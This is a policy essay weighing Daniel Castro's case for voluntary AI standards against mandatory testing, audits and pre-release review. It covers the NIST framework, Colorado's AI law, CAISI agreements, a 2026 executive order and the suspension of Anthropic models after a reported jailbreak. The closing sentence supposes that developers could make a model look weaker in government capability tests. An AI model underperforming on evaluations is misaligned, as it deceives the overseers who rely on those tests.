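Castro did not discuss broken promises in the 2023 joint statement or in his ten principles. In a note to the principles, he cited his own 2011 report on the benefits and limitations of self-regulation in online advertising, but he did not discuss those limitations in his argument about AI. He could adopt Mueller and Yoo's reply that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against firms that deceive the public, including those that falsely claim to follow a standard. That power would not stop a company from openly withdrawing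 its promise.

### Companies that cut corners

Voluntary measures can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. If one lender pays for thorough bias testing and its rival does not, the rival can offer cheaper loans. Critics such as Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, want AI laboratories to answer to the public interest. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

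Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards, such as those on bias, may cost a firm money without any immediate return. They still expect firms to comply, partly to avoid lawsuits or a public backlash, and partly because governments might otherwise impose stricter rules. The threat of stricter rules works only while it is credible, so Castro's arguments against new regulation could weaken one of the incentives that make voluntary standards effective.

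Castro did not answer this objection in his ten principles, and one of them arguably supports it. He wrote that if an obligation is necessary to protect consumers, all firms should meet it regardless of size. A voluntary measure cannot guarantee that, because it applies only to firms that choose to join.

### Should soft law lead to hard law?

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu agrees with Castro that soft law is faster and that legislation can be out of date before it leaves committee. But Liu sees voluntary measures as a first stage, in which governments test rules before making the successful ones enforceable.

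Liu's model is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it. A year later an executive order required agencies to use it, and those that did poorly risked their IT budgets. The framework then spread through government contracts, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

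Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration announced in 2012 and intended to turn into law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation is that the government controlled its own agencies' budgets and contracts but had no similar power over companies such as Facebook. Since the government also buys a lot of AI, Liu thinks it can use the cybersecurity approach again.

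The cybersecurity case only partly supports Liu, because the framework is still voluntary for most private companies that run critical infrastructure. It became compulsory where the government was the manager or the customer. Castro might not object to that, since he and New suggested in 2019 that departments use standards to check products before buying them.

Liu wants officials to plan the move to enforceable rules from the start, while Castro wants them to explore voluntary options first and regulate only if they decide it is necessary. But his ten principles include no deadline or minimum level of compliance for deciding that a voluntary measure has failed.

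## How do Castro and his colleagues respond when voluntary measures become requirements?

Since 2023, American officials and legislators have repeatedly proposed or passed measures that would make AI guidance or testing mandatory. Omaar opposed compulsory audits in 2024, and Castro opposed compulsory government approval of AI models in 2026. Both supported NIST's work as long as it remained voluntary for companies.

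### Three routes to legal force

A voluntary measure can gain legal force in three ways. The government can require its own agencies and suppliers to follow it, legislators can protect companies that follow it, or they can order companies to comply.

A president can bind federal agencies without a new statute, as President Trump did for AI security in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. He directed agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must follow those instructions, but developers can still refuse to have their models tested.

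Agencies can also make good practice a condition of contracts and grants. NTIA (2024) recommended that the federal government require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt "sound AI governance and assurance practices". A supplier might use the AI RMF to show it had such practices, though NTIA's fact sheet on the proposal does not name the framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 205, contained a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has followed a named standard or framework. The law covered AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. The law firm Manatt, in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI*, gave the AI RMF as an example of a framework that a company could rely on in its defence. An amended version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), required a company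 using this defence to run a programme that complied with a recognised framework and to take specified measures to discover and correct violations.

The two retailers from the worked example show why the second condition matters. Both followed the AI RMF, but one set its limit at 0.65 and did nothing about a selection ratio of 0.70. If that ratio reflected unlawful discrimination, a safe harbour based on the framework alone would protect this retailer as well as its more careful rival. Under the Colorado bill, the less careful retailer would probably lose the defence because it found the gap and did not correct it.

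Colorado's law also required companies that used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to set up a risk management programme. They should consider NIST's AI RMF when drafting the programme, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation*. The framework was therefore only a reference point for the contents of the compulsory programme.

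These provisions no longer reliably describe a company's duties in Colorado. In 2026 legislators passed SB 189, which moved the law's focus from managing risk to transparency, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains. State Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the original law, led the revision but was unhappy that it was less comprehensive. The AI company xAI had sued over the original law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case.

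### Would a compulsory AI RMF fit Castro's principles?

Castro appears not to have discussed this question, but his preference for performance rules suggests that he would object to a compulsory AI RMF, which would consist mostly of process rules. The retailer with the 0.65 limit would fully comply with those rules.

Making the framework mandatory would also conflict with its design, which lets companies choose the subcategories they apply. If legislators kept that choice, companies would largely set their own legal duties, but without it a small firm would have to work through all 72 subcategories. A safe harbour avoids part of this problem because a company can decide whether the protection is worth the effort, but it still rewards companies for following a process rather than for the results.

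### The 2023 executive order and the NTIA report

Omaar welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, partly for its advice on the AI RMF. Castro was less impressed, telling Politico that there was "a huge gap between goals and reality" throughout the order, according to ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). Castro was questioning whether the government could achieve Biden's goals, and Omaar had a similar worry about the order's call for new standards, but neither was objecting to a requirement.

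Five months later, on 27 March 2024, NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems, in some cases both before and after release. It also suggested that the government keep registries of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and audits. Its other recommendations covered guidance and support, such as better test data and clearer advice on what companies should disclose.

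In *NTIA's AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*, Omaar called the report "a mixed bag". She found the guidance and support useful, because organisations need to know what to disclose and regulators need better tools to evaluate systems. NTIA's proposed guidance included guidelines for audits and certification for auditors, so she apparently accepted that the government should help define a good audit, but she objected to making companies pay for one.

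Her main reason was cost. She wanted businesses to hire developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". This argument leaves out what an audit might find. For instance, an outside auditor could have discovered from a lender's own records that its model overstated one group's risk by two-thirds. Whether compulsory audits are worthwhile depends on how often they find such errors, and neither Omaar's statement nor NTIA's fact sheet gives an estimate.

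Castro recommended audits of high-risk systems in 2025, when he argued against a ban on superintelligence. NTIA had also limited its proposed audit requirement to high-risk systems. The remaining disagreement may therefore be only about whether the law should require such audits.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

The Trump administration took up pre-release testing of AI models in May 2026, at first by agreement with developers. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after public release. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

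Carvao (2026) noted in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities, which the companies then patched. That is some evidence that voluntary testing can make models safer.

Officials were also considering a stricter approach at the same time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised fears about cyberattacks, and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later appeared to soften that position.

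Carvao quotes a post on X in which Castro warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Castro made clear in a longer article that month that he supported voluntary testing and opposed requiring government permission. Carvao's article, however, presents the warning as criticism of the administration's change of course, which could suggest that Castro opposed the testing agreements.

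### Castro's case against pre-approval

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) accepted that the cybersecurity concerns were legitimate but rejected the comparison with medicines. Drugs act physically on the body, whereas he regards AI models as information products, closer to software, publishing or speech. American law generally lets people publish first and holds them liable afterwards for harms such as fraud or defamation.

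The comparison with publishing is weakest for the models that prompted the debate, because an AI agent can carry out parts of a cyberattack itself, while a book can only describe how to commit a crime. Liability after an attack also does little for the victims if the attacker is out of reach and the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

Castro also expected long delays. He pointed out that developers often measure development cycles in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the deadline for review. If a developer releases a major model every six months, a five-year review would span ten release cycles. A review limited to 30 days would add about a sixth to each cycle, or less if it ran alongside the developer's own testing.

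Castro's concern about politics would apply even to a quick review. Anthropic got into a dispute with the Department of War after seeking limits on how the military could use its models. Castro argued that this dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. He thought a permission system would lead developers to compete less on technical merit and more on their standing with regulators.

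He also repeated his 2024 point about open models from abroad and added that the deeper problem was insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI.

Castro did not use his preference for performance rules in this argument. It would not have helped him much, because a law barring the release of any model that can break into a specified set of well-defended systems without human help would be a performance rule, though a compulsory test with no pass mark would be closer to a process rule.

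Instead of pre-approval, Castro wanted Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models and develop targeted safeguards. He valued CAISI's cooperative approach and contrasted it with the EU's AI Act, which he described as centred on compliance obligations and penalties. He noted that the major developers had generally not objected to giving the government access.

He warned that officials might use government contracts, which many frontier developers hold, to impose conditions without legislation or formal rules. That might avoid a licensing system, he wrote, but companies would still not know how much influence the government had over their releases. He therefore objects to informal pressure as well as statutes.

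### The June order and the suspension of Anthropic's models

In Executive Order 14409, Trump asked developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. He called this a "voluntary framework", according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) agrees that the order is voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including a review window before release and classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency runs.

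Michelle Lopes Maldonado, associate director of AI policy at Castro's organisation, the Center for Data Innovation, responded in *New Executive Order Takes Constructive Approach to AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). She praised the administration for "explicitly rejecting mandatory licensing requirements" but did not mention the review window or the benchmarks. Yet a developer with large federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review, which is close to the problem Castro had described a month earlier.

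Outsiders also cannot easily judge how voluntary the system is. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration stopped two models without using any testing law. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone. According to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the decision came about after security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary.

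Lutnick later let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor interpreted his letter as the start of a system in which the government controls the release of frontier models (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

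The government used export control law in this case rather than turning a voluntary test into a duty, so the case fits none of the three routes. Lawyers disagree about whether export control law covers foreigners' access to a model on American servers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

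Neither Castro nor ITIF appears to have commented on the suspension. The suspension supports his warning that officials with power over releases may use it unpredictably. But it also weakens his case, because officials had that power even though Congress had created no approval system. Rasser argues that because there was no trusted process, one company's unverified claims determined what happened to another's product. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with clear legal powers and safeguards against political or industry control.

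### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Sexton (2026) drew a similar lesson from the suspension in *Check Before Launch*, a 20 August memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. Sexton wants every new frontier model to be independently evaluated before release and kept off the market if it fails. The two main weaknesses Sexton sees in the voluntary system are that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic testing and that developers can withdraw at any time.

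Castro and Sexton both want more money for CAISI, worry about political interference, and accept that most developers cooperate. Sexton proposes a budget of at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times the present one. Congress could provide that without making any test compulsory, so the first weakness is not an argument against Castro's approach.

The second weakness is harder for him to answer. A voluntary agreement gives CAISI no power to stop a developer from refusing a test or releasing a model despite a bad result. A company with a risky model and a close competitor has the strongest reason to skip the test. The major developers' past cooperation is therefore limited evidence of what they would do if a test threatened an important release.

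Sexton concedes that mandatory federal reviews can take years and that a future administration could misuse a power to block releases. To limit these problems, Sexton wants decisions to be transparent, temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton also considers giving the work to licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. They might be quicker and less political than an agency, but developers would pay them, which could make them reluctant to fail a model.

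Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had included such auditors in the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, announced the bill on 23 July. According to BillTrack50, it would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave states their powers to protect consumers and minors.

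Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

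Castro does not appear to have answered Sexton's memo. In his November article for the Center for Data Innovation, he responded to a different Third Way memo, "Tech Realism", which proposed a middle way between opposing all oversight and banning AI. He said its priorities, including safety guardrails and consumer protection, were important, but complained that it did not address what the government should do to help AI deliver economic and social benefits.

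### A legal definition from CAISI

Eight days after Sexton's memo, Maldonado proposed a way to give CAISI's work legal force. Her article, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), is about the laws that California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed for the most capable AI models. She wanted these laws to cover the right models and did not ask legislators to repeal them.

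The three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Maldonado argued that this figure has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, but she cited a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. Developers can also stay below the threshold by deriving a small model that keeps much of a large one's ability. The threshold may therefore cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

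Maldonado wanted Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector, and to update it regularly. The proposal fits the argument Castro and New made in 2019 that oversight needs sound technical work. But if legislators adopted CAISI's definition, CAISI would in effect decide which developers had to comply, even though it gave no orders. A developer whose model nearly met the definition would then have a reason to make the model look weaker in CAISI's tests.
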